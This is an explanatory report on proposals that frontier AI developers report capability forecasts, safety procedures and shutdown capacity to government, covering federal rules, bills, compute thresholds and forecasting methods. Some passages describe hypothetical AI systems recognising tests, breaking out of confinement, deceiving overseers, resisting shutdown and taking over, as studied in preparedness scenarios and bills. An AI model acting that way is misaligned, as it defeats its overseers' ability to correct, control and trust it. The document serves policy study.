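# Requiring frontier AI developers to report capability predictions, safety procedures and shutdown capacity to government

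## The three disclosures and where the proposal comes from

Some researchers and legislators want the companies that build the most powerful AI models to report to government on what they are building. A 2024 paper on the US government's readiness for AI emergencies sets out one version of the idea, in which a company would make three disclosures. It would predict which capabilities relevant to national security its next model will gain, describe the procedures that keep the resulting risk acceptable, and explain how it could shut the model down or delete it in an emergency. No federal statute requires these disclosures. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the field from November 2026, describes several bipartisan bills in Congress that would impose audits, incident reports or shutdown mechanisms, none of which had yet become law.

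Suppose a company plans to start training a new model in March. Its filing might run as follows (all the figures are invented):

1. *Predictions.* By the end of training in September there is a 70% chance that the model will be able to find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used server software without human help. There is a 10% chance that it will be able to give a biology graduate substantial help in making a biological weapon.
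2. *Safety procedures.* The company tests the model every two weeks and halts training if the model passes a fixed score on the cyberattack test. Twelve employees have access to the file that contains the model. A filter blocks requests about dangerous pathogens. The company puts the chance of a mass-casualty attack with the model's help below 1 in 100,000.
3. *Shutdown.* Either of two duty officers can stop the training run and every copy on the company's servers within 30 minutes. Backups sit at three sites, and deleting them all takes a day. The last rehearsal, in January, took 22 minutes.

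The capability predictions concern a model that does not yet exist when the developer files them. The account of safety procedures describes current practice, so an inspector could visit and compare it with what people actually do. The shutdown plan is for an emergency that may never happen, and short of a real emergency, only a rehearsal gives much idea of whether the plan would work.

### The basic terms

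The company in the example is a frontier developer, meaning one that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A law needs a more precise definition, and one common way to provide it is to set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, a transparency law whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company can estimate compute before training begins, but it is only a stand-in for what legislators care about and doesn't show whether the finished model could help to make a weapon.

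Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it, which is why so much of the debate is about who has a copy. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These models are called open-weight, and their developers cannot recall them.

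A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm if people misuse it or if nobody controls it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition and the ability to spread copies of itself. American legal texts have mostly used a shorter list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and escape from human control. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 named those three, and SB 53 covers much the same capabilities. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic took to lawmakers in October 2026 does too, but it mentions only biological weapons in the first category.

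Developers cannot simply promise to leave dangerous capabilities out of their models, because some of those capabilities are also valuable. Skill at finding software flaws helps engineers repair them, and long-term planning is useful to almost everyone. Models also pick up abilities in training that nobody intended, so a developer may not know what a model can do until after testing it.

### The 2024 paper

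*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to a sudden national security threat from AI. It uses a form of scenario analysis, in which planners describe a possible crisis in detail and look for points where the response would fail. This version has five steps: name a threat, describe how it could plausibly unfold, list ways officials could detect it, list ways they could prevent or respond to it, and look for gaps.

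The authors openly state the assumptions behind the stories. They assume that AI progress could accelerate sharply once AI systems do AI research. They also assume that models could acquire dangerous capabilities and become agents that pursue goals, while techniques for controlling them lag behind and developers fail to determine what those goals are. The authors claim only that enough experts find these assumptions plausible to make preparation prudent. They concede that some of the threats become considerably less likely if all of the assumptions are false.

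The first scenario is loss of control. A company has a model that speeds up its research two- or threefold, then builds a successor that speeds it up about tenfold. Tests show that the successor can recognise when it is being tested, can find flaws in the software that confines it, and is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. The safety team asks for a slowdown. Management refuses because it fears that a less careful rival will build such a system first, and the company keeps automating its research until its own staff can no longer follow the work. The story ends with the AI system taking over. The paper describes its particular version of that ending as quite unlikely and focuses mostly on the earlier period, when people inside the company can already see the danger and officials may not. Some employees in the story want to warn the government but do not know whom to contact.

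In the second scenario, a more cautious developer has an equally capable model and plans to pause for at least a few months while it works on safeguards. A foreign power steals the weights first, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. The government has few options after the theft, so the paper's advice for this scenario focuses almost entirely on prevention.

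The third scenario concerns biological weapons. A company tests a model, finds dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards that stop it from answering questions about such weapons. Some of the company's scientists doubt that the safeguards will hold, but executives side with the optimists and publish the weights, which cannot then be recalled. Within a few months, somebody discovers a cheap way around the safeguards.

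The three disclosures appear only in the loss-of-control scenario, in a passage about how officials might notice trouble. Formal reporting from companies is one of five channels discussed there, along with interviews with employees, tests by government institutes, whistleblowers and publicly available information. The passage first lists what Executive Order 14110, then in force, already required developers to report: planned training, security measures, who held the weights, and the results of any safety tests. A single sentence then names all three disclosures as things developers "may be required" to report if the requirements ever expand.

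This gives the proposal little support. Wasil and colleagues do not say what form the disclosures should take or which agency should receive them, and they never argue for the three as a package. The disclosures are also not among the ten formal recommendations in the paper's summary, which include regular government interviews with staff at AI companies, a hotline with trained personnel, auditors inside the companies, emergency drills and better protection of model weights. Citing the paper as a worked-out case for compulsory reporting reads too much into it. This report added the dates and probabilities in the imagined filing above, for instance, because without them nobody could later tell whether a prediction had come true.

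The details of each disclosure are in the source that the paper cites for it. For predictions, it cites Shevlane and colleagues, who want developers to study weaker models before a large training run and try to forecast the run's results. For safety procedures, it cites *Affirmative safety* by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), who would make developers show regulators that risks stay below fixed thresholds. For shutdown, it cites SB 1047, a defunct California bill whose text is available in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The idea of deleting a model goes beyond the bill's definition of "full shutdown", which covers only stopping one.

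The paper does not discuss whether such filings would have changed the outcome of its stories, but at a rough guess they could have helped a good deal in the loss-of-control case. A prediction of a tenfold speed-up in research, filed before training, would have given officials time, and they would have known from the shutdown plan what they could ask for. Even so, the paper warns that a junior official might not know where to send such a report, and that a senior one might not see why faster research is a security problem.

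In the theft case, the filing might have prompted a demand for better security beforehand. After the theft, the developer's shutdown plan would work only on its own copies. The biological weapons case is the most awkward for the proposal, because the executives believed in their safeguards and would have filed a confident but wrong description of them. Such a filing protects the public only if someone who reads it knows enough to doubt it and has the authority to act on that doubt.

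### Predictions, test results and incident reports

Much existing regulation already asks companies for information about AI risks, and it is easy to confuse a prediction with other kinds of report. The imagined company files its prediction about server software in March. In July it tests the half-trained model and finds that the model breaks into four practice systems out of ten; that figure is a test result. In November criminals use the finished model to attack a hospital, and the company notifies the authorities. That notice is an incident report, since it tells them about something that has already gone wrong. SB 53 requires notices of this last sort, normally within 15 days of the developer's discovering the incident. (Usage varies. Shevlane and colleagues write "incident reporting" when they mean the sharing of worrying test results with other developers or regulators.)

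Officials can do more with an earlier report but can rely on it less. An outsider with access to the model can check a test result by repeating the test, but nobody can check a prediction that way, and a prediction that turns out wrong may still have been honest.

Predictions would, however, fill a gap that Wasil and colleagues found in the executive order. The order required developers to share the results of safety tests but not to run any, so a company that ran no tests had no results to share. A law could still require that company to predict what its model would be able to do.

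The order also did not require a company to tell anyone if staff noticed an alarming ability during development, outside any formal test. A prediction made before the training run would not cover this case either, unless the developer had a duty to update it. To address this gap, the paper proposes interviews, the hotline and auditors inside the companies, which rely more on people than on paperwork.

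### Disclosure and approval

A company with a duty to disclose files its report and continues its work, and officials who object to what they read need some other legal power to stop it. If the company has a duty to obtain approval, it must wait for permission. Both duties differ from the accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, which relies largely on voluntary measures, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

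SB 53 is a disclosure law, since a developer may release a model once it has published the required documents. The main requirement of a June 2026 House bill is also disclosure. Developers would have to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). By contrast, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which no advanced model could be released without approval.

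Other proposals fall in between. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. Anthropic's draft would require testing and disclosure of the findings, but the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to halt a model. It could seek that order only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

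Something close to government approval has also developed without a statute. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8, 2026, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch it broadly. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, interprets this as formalising a practice of government approval for frontier model releases.

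Two of the 2024 proposal's three sources go beyond disclosure. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a working shutdown capability before they began training a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that a pending federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would similarly require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The affirmative-safety paper goes further by placing the burden of proof on the developer, which would have to satisfy a regulator before developing or deploying a high-risk system.

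The emergency-preparedness paper made these demands much lighter by turning them into items on a form. The item on safety procedures refers to keeping risks "below acceptable levels", but it no longer says who decides what is acceptable. The affirmative-safety scheme leaves that decision to the regulator, and gives 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative ceiling for the risk of a major biological attack with AI's help. If the law only required developers to report and set no such figure, a developer would choose its own ceiling and then report that it had stayed below it.

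## Who would report, when, and to which agency

The US government has tried to set up routine reporting by AI developers only once. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information regularly from companies that were building, or intended to build, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Because companies can't apply that definition to a model they haven't built yet, the order also set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, which they could check in advance.

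Commerce gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and surveys industries that supply the military. On January 26, 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described that survey as a pilot and announced a draft rule that would make the reporting permanent.

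### The draft rule, step by step

The draft, in the Federal Register (2024), applied to any US company or individual that was carrying out a training run above the threshold or planned to do so within six months. It also applied to anyone who acquired a computing cluster above a certain size. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, they would have emailed the bureau a list of these activities, including everything planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. A company whose answers were incomplete would have had 14 days to resubmit them. If the bureau wanted something clarified, the company would have had seven days to reply, though it could have asked for longer. A company that stopped doing such work would still have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

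How much warning officials got would have depended on when a company made its plans relative to the notification dates. Suppose the imagined company from the previous section starts its training run on March 1, and the bureau needs two weeks to send its questions. If the company has made the plan by January 15, the run appears in that day's notification, and the answers are due on February 28, the day before training starts. If it makes the plan on January 20, it need not mention the run until April 15, and its answers are not due until May 29, when the run is nearly half finished. The company obeys the rule in both cases, and it never has to wait for the bureau before it starts training.

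The bureau's questions had to cover the topics named in the order: training plans, security, custody of the weights and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They also had to cover anything else about safety, reliability or national security risk.

Only one of the three disclosures in the 2024 proposal, the account of safety procedures, is clearly on this list. The draft rule did not mention capability predictions or shutdown plans. But the listed topics were a minimum, and the last one is very broad, so the bureau could probably have asked for both without changing the rule. Companies could not have known in advance which questions they would have to answer.

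The reporting burden looks small. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of full-time work for one person. The low end was zero because all or virtually all of the models then in use fell below the compute threshold.

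### Could the government use the Defense Production Act?

Congress had not passed a law about AI reporting, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. One provision lets the president demand information needed to administer the act, including information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense.

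The bureau argued that makers of military aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore needs to know who is building those models, whether they work reliably and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. It also wanted the results of tests for dangerous capabilities so that the government could prepare the defense industry for adversaries who use such models.

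Opponents of the order thought this stretched a law about military supply into a general power to regulate AI in peacetime. The text the bureau cited partly supports each side. It doesn't require a war or a declared emergency, and its definition of national defense includes homeland security. The bureau had also been surveying industries in peacetime for years. But the act authorises requests for information that serve its own purposes, which are mostly about production.

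Some of the draft's questions fit that purpose much better than others. A study of industrial capacity would ordinarily ask where computing clusters are located. A test for whether a model can copy itself is harder to justify as part of such a study. The bureau argued that the result would help the government decide whether to invest in countermeasures or better safeguards, but the same reasoning would cover almost any hazard in almost any industry. No court appears to have settled the matter while the order was in force. A statute that required the reports directly would avoid the question, and a new president could not cancel it unilaterally.

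### What became of the order and the rule

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, when the bureau had not yet issued a final rule. The bureau's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the reporting rule at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

The entry is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish the rule. Items carry over from one edition of these agendas to the next, and the administration was dismantling other AI rules at the time. The draft could legally have survived the revocation, because it also cited the Defense Production Act and an older order that delegated the act's powers to Commerce. But the revocation removed the instruction to use those powers on AI developers. The bureau does not appear to have issued the rule or formally withdrawn it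 since.

So the January 2024 survey was the only round of compulsory federal reporting that took place. Its answers are confidential by law, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were. Federal policy has since moved toward voluntary measures. Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order establishing voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies.

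### Choosing a trigger

The 10^26 line outlived the order. California's SB 53 uses it, and so does a 2025 bill on federal testing described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. To work out its position before training starts, a developer can use a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter, two to produce an output (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The draft rule also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

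Training a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10^13) takes 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^25 operations. This is 4% below the reporting threshold, so the developer has nothing to report. Training the same model on 50 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the duty applies. The two models would probably be hard to tell apart in use. The model reaches the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens, and a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could use less data than that.

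A developer might also stay under the threshold by counting its training runs separately. After the main run, developers usually train a model further, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the developer's software rewards good results. If the first model above went through another 10^25 operations of this training, its total would be 1.06 × 10^26. The draft rule counted such later stages as training but did not say whether a developer had to add separate runs together. A final rule could easily fix this.

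The separate trigger for hardware gave officials a way to check developers' reports. It covered clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, and owners had to report them whether or not anyone had announced a plan to train a large model on them. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, but even at 40% it would take only 29 days.

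Compute thresholds have had critics from the beginning, including Omaar (2024), who objected to them in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. A serious problem with any such threshold is that training keeps getting more efficient. If, for illustration, better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations this year would need 6 × 10^25 next year, and a company could then build an equally dangerous model without having to report it.

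*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) also points out that developers can draw new abilities from an existing model without a large training run, for example by adding software that lets it use tools.

The 2023 order told Commerce to update the compute threshold, but which way it should move depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to track a fixed danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to cover only the handful of companies at the frontier has to rise as they build larger models. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a pending bill, mentions a power to raise the bill's thresholds but none to lower them. U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have left the direction open and required Commerce to recommend changes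 to the definition at least every two years.

A threshold based on training cost has the same weakness, and it is worse because the price of computing also falls. SB 1047, the defunct California bill, combined the 10^26 line with a training cost of more than $100 million. Suppose 10^18 operations cost one dollar. The model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations then costs $120 million. If a year later the same capability takes half the compute and each operation is 30% cheaper, training costs $42 million. Cost is also easier to dispute than compute, since accountants can disagree about how to count failed runs, salaries and chips the company already owned.

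Annual revenue is simpler to verify and does not shrink when training gets cheaper. But it measures the size of a business and gives officials no information about its models. A company can raise a lot of money and train a powerful model before it sells anything. For example, the AI company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion when its website had about 320 words, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A revenue test could easily miss such a company, which is a reason to count spending as well.

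The remaining option is to base the reporting duty on what a model can do. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could with modification, at tasks posing a serious national risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in June, would have the Commerce Secretary set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that meet them. This option comes closest to what legislators care about, and efficiency gains do not weaken it. But somebody must measure the capability before the duty applies, so the duty would come too late to require a prediction before training. Commerce could solve this by designating a developer based on its earlier models and requiring it to report on the next one.

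Models that a company uses only internally are also difficult to cover, and they matter because the dangerous system in the loss-of-control scenario was one of them. The draft rule covered them because its duty began with training and did not depend on release. The 2024 bill before the U.S. Congress covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", and a developer could argue that a model confined to its own research staff had no users in the intended sense. A revenue test also suits internal models poorly, because such a model may speed up a company's research without bringing in any sales. Official designation could in principle reach internal models, but officials would first have to know that they existed.

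Training compute seems the best of these triggers for a report that is due before a model exists, provided that the duty covers internal models and officials can lower the threshold. It is a poor measure of danger, so a model's absence from the reports would not show that it is safe.

### Reports prompted by an event

A quarterly schedule is slow when something unexpected happens. Suppose the imagined company tests its half-trained model on July 20 and finds that it can break into practice systems. Under the draft rule, the next notification would be due on October 15. If the bureau again took two weeks to send questions, the answers would be due on November 28, more than four months after the test, when the finished model might already be on sale.

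Moran's bill takes a different approach. A developer would have seven days to notify Commerce after it knew, or reasonably believed, that reportable activity had occurred, and less time if there was an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. If the July test showed a serious enough ability to attack important software, the report would be due on July 27. (The FRONTIER Act is quicker still for incidents, with a limit of 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes.)

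Despite its title, the bill covers a good deal more than accidents. Developers would have to report:

- attempts by a model to evade oversight, deceive its operators or resist shutdown;
- theft of weights, or a serious attempt at it;
- capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can substantially speed up or automate AI research;
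- near misses in which only luck, or somebody outside the company, prevented serious harm.

Under the two middle groups of capabilities, developers would report many test results to Commerce before anyone was hurt. But like the 2023 order, the bill doesn't require developers to run any tests. The words "when unprompted" could create another gap, because researchers normally give their models instructions, and a company could say that its research model had only ever done what somebody asked. The bill also would not have required the imagined company to file its March prediction, since nothing had happened yet.

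The bill is clearer than the draft rule about where a report goes next. Commerce could share it with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement. If the report presented an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee heads. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, describes the 48-hour rule as covering evidence that a model can improve itself, but the bill would trigger the rule only if that evidence also amounted to an imminent or continuing risk. The bill also sets a 30-day limit, but a cross-reference appears to apply it only to supplementary reports. On a literal reading, an ordinary first report has no deadline for reaching Congress.

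To encourage developers to be frank, the bill would keep reports out of lawsuits and public-records requests. No government body could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Agencies could still use it to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. The line between preventing a risk and regulating a company is unclear, so a developer would probably dispute an official's attempt to stop a training run on the basis of a report. A company that broke the reporting rules would face penalties of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately.

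The bill had one sponsor when it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on June 25, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

### Getting the report to someone who can use it

Both federal schemes send reports to Commerce, which does not defend hospitals from hackers or prepare for epidemics. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, designed a system to address this problem. They borrowed from how software companies handle security flaws. A researcher who finds one usually tells the company privately so it can fix the software before criminals learn of the flaw.

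In their version, "finders", who include developers and outside researchers, report worrying capabilities to a single government coordinator. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. The coordinator passes the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on a particular danger. The designers want the president or Congress to name a lead agency for each kind of risk in advance, because they found that nobody was clearly responsible for newer problems such as deception by AI systems.

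One of their two worked examples is a model that turns out, before release, to be good at cyberattacks. The developer reports it, and the government and the developer then use the model's own skill to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the other, somebody improves a freely available tool for biological design so that it gives real help in designing pathogens. No frontier developer is involved, and a report based on the general compute line would never arrive. (The 2023 order had a lower line of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Commerce planned to cover in a separate survey.)

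Reporting a model's capabilities is only partly comparable to reporting a software flaw. A software company can usually publish a repair, which its customers then install. If a model can find flaws in thousands of programs, many different people must make thousands of repairs, and they may not know they are at risk. Early notice is more useful in that case, but much of the work falls on defenders who did not create the problem.

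When Commerce asked for comments on its draft, IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also recommended a voluntary way for individual employees and third parties to report. This would help staff like those in the loss-of-control story, who were alarmed but did not know whom to call.

Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, without prompting, that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report everything to avoid liability, or to report too little if they fear that legal protections won't cover what they disclose. The designers cite the CyberTipline, the American reporting system for child sexual abuse material, as a warning that too many reports can overwhelm the people who must read them. Moran's bill would require Commerce to describe the reportable categories clearly and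 minimize ambiguity. This would be a large part of Commerce's work, because the bill itself uses terms such as "materially accelerate".

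## How a developer predicts what a model will be able to do

Before a large training run, a developer knows how much computing power it plans to use, how its earlier models did on tests, and how fast models have been improving. To file a capability prediction, it has to use those facts to predict what a model that doesn't exist yet will be able to do. Several methods help with part of this, but the most precise one predicts a quantity that officials have little reason to care about.

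### From compute to loss

A language model trains by guessing the next token in a text, over and over. Its loss measures how badly it guesses: the lower the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, roughly along a curve called a scaling law:

L(C) = a C^(−b) + c

Here L is the loss and C is training compute. The developer trains some small models and fits the curve to their results to find the positive numbers a, b and c. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict every next word.

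Suppose that b is 0.05 and c is 1.5, and that the first term is 1.0 for a model trained with 10^24 operations. Training with 100 times more compute multiplies the first term by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79. The predicted loss therefore falls from 2.5 to 2.29.

The best-known use of this method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. It made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results.

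But a fall in loss from 2.5 to 2.29 doesn't show whether a model can break into a server. Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, very little of which is about attacking servers or growing pathogens, so a model could get much better at either while the average hardly changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, notes that individual capabilities sometimes change abruptly during training, which makes this kind of extrapolation fail even when the overall loss is predictable.

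### From loss to a test score

OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to a skill, GPT-4's pass rate on a set of short programming problems called HumanEval. It extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of the compute and registered its predictions before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

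OpenAI could use this method only on problems that every small model solved at least once, given enough attempts, because it could not estimate a pass rate of nearly zero. This limits the method's use for predicting dangerous capabilities, because the tasks that worry officials are often ones that no small model has ever completed.

Many forecasters now use an S-shaped curve for this step. Weak models score close to zero (or to chance, on a multiple-choice test), scores climb quickly in the middle, and strong models level off near the top. A common formula is

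score = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

where t rises in a straight line with the model's general ability. Moving t from −3 to −2 raises the score from 5% to 12%, while moving it from −1 to 0 raises it from 27% to 50%. A developer whose models are all at the bottom of the curve has to guess where the steep part begins.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted such curves without having to train small models. They collected standard test scores for 77 published models and condensed the scores into a few measures of ability, one of which accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. They then used data from weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent on tasks that take many steps. They also published predictions for several tasks on which ability had seemed to appear suddenly, and these held up on models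 released afterwards.

Other attempts to predict capabilities have been less successful. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests work. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 5% and the most tempting wrong answer 4%. A larger model gives them 10% and 12%, so it gets the question wrong even though it is more likely to produce the right answer than the small model was. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. On one science test, the probability of the right answer closely tracked compute for about 90% of the questions, but that share fell to about 40% when the researchers measured the probability relative to the other options.

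*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend or got worse. Whether a task was predictable could also depend on the research group's set-up.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted a curve directly from compute to test accuracy, because errors build up when a forecaster predicts loss first and then accuracy. For models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those they had fitted, their predictions were off by an average of about two percentage points across twelve tests. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network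 to extrapolate and got a similar average error on 66 tasks.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Apple team controlled its own training recipe and did not extrapolate very far, while Lourie and colleagues compared results from groups that had made different choices. A frontier developer is closer to the Apple team's position, which is a reason to ask the developer, rather than an outsider, for the forecast. But the tests in these studies mostly cover ordinary reading, reasoning, maths and programming. Predicting a school maths score to within two percentage points is poor evidence that anyone could predict skill at making weapons as closely.

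New training methods can also make an old curve obsolete. Gains from training after the main run vary widely, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated a ceiling, the score that only about 2% of finished models at a given level of compute exceed. A ceiling fitted to older models still held for newer ones on four of six tests, but in maths it kept rising. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) instead had judges compare pairs of models' answers on tests that had become too easy. Its forecasts were also wrong in maths, where they underestimated the reasoning models of early 2025. The ceiling is the better thing to predict in a safety filing, because an attacker will look for a better-than-average version of the model.

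A forecaster who doesn't know a model's compute can start from its release date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used release dates to predict how highly users would rate the best models, then used those ratings to predict the models' scores on harder tests. Tested on past models, the method was typically off by about 9.5 percentage points. The paper forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, with simple tools, or 66% with better ones. It warned that these figures might be too low because the method ignored the extra computing that newer models use for each answer.

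### Testing smaller and earlier models

A developer can also test models it already has for the dangerous capability itself. Shevlane and colleagues recommend studying weaker models, including those from previous training runs and experimental ones built to prepare for the new run. The developer looks for abilities that grow with scale and repeats the tests at regular intervals during the run. If the results are alarming, Shevlane and colleagues recommend that it delay or pause the run, change the training method, or train a smaller model.

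The imagined company from the earlier sections might build models with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the planned compute, and let each attack 200 practice systems. If they break into 0, 2 and 20 of the systems, the company can begin to estimate a trend. If all three score zero, that is only weak evidence that the full-scale model will fail too. A model that fails all 200 times could still have a true success rate of about 1.5%, and a capability that appears only at full scale would also produce zeros in all three smaller models.

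Partly trained versions of the planned model can help a developer predict its capabilities, since they share its design and data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes research that used both smaller models and early versions of the target model to predict whether it would memorise a given passage. Early versions don't exist yet when a developer files a prediction before training, but results from them are a good reason to revise that filing later.

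Some abilities stay hidden even in a finished model. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems if it wrote out its reasoning first. They also worry that a model could recognise a test and deliberately behave well during it. In both cases the developer would be extrapolating from scores that understated the model's abilities.

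Biological weapons raise a further problem because the risk depends on how much a model helps a person. Measuring this directly means giving people tasks with and without the model, which can take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using past trials to estimate how ordinary test scores relate to measured help, then using that relationship to forecast how much each new model would help. Developers would run new human trials as spot checks and whenever a forecast passed a fixed threshold. This would make regular filings practical, but it is still only a proposal, and the relationship could easily change when models are trained differently.

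### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can finish. Its researchers give a model many tasks and record how long skilled people take over each one. A model usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and its 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. (The 50% horizon is longer, so a figure without a success rate means little.)

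The horizon has grown exponentially, which makes it easy to extrapolate. If H is today's horizon and D is the doubling time in months, the projected horizon after m months is H × 2^(m/D). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

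A weakness of the method is that METR can most easily score tasks with a clear right answer. The update also included some tasks that call for judgement, and models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply.

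His objection is strong for research but weaker for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. Progress on tasks with clear answers should therefore carry over fairly well to hacking, though real targets are messier than test systems and have defenders.

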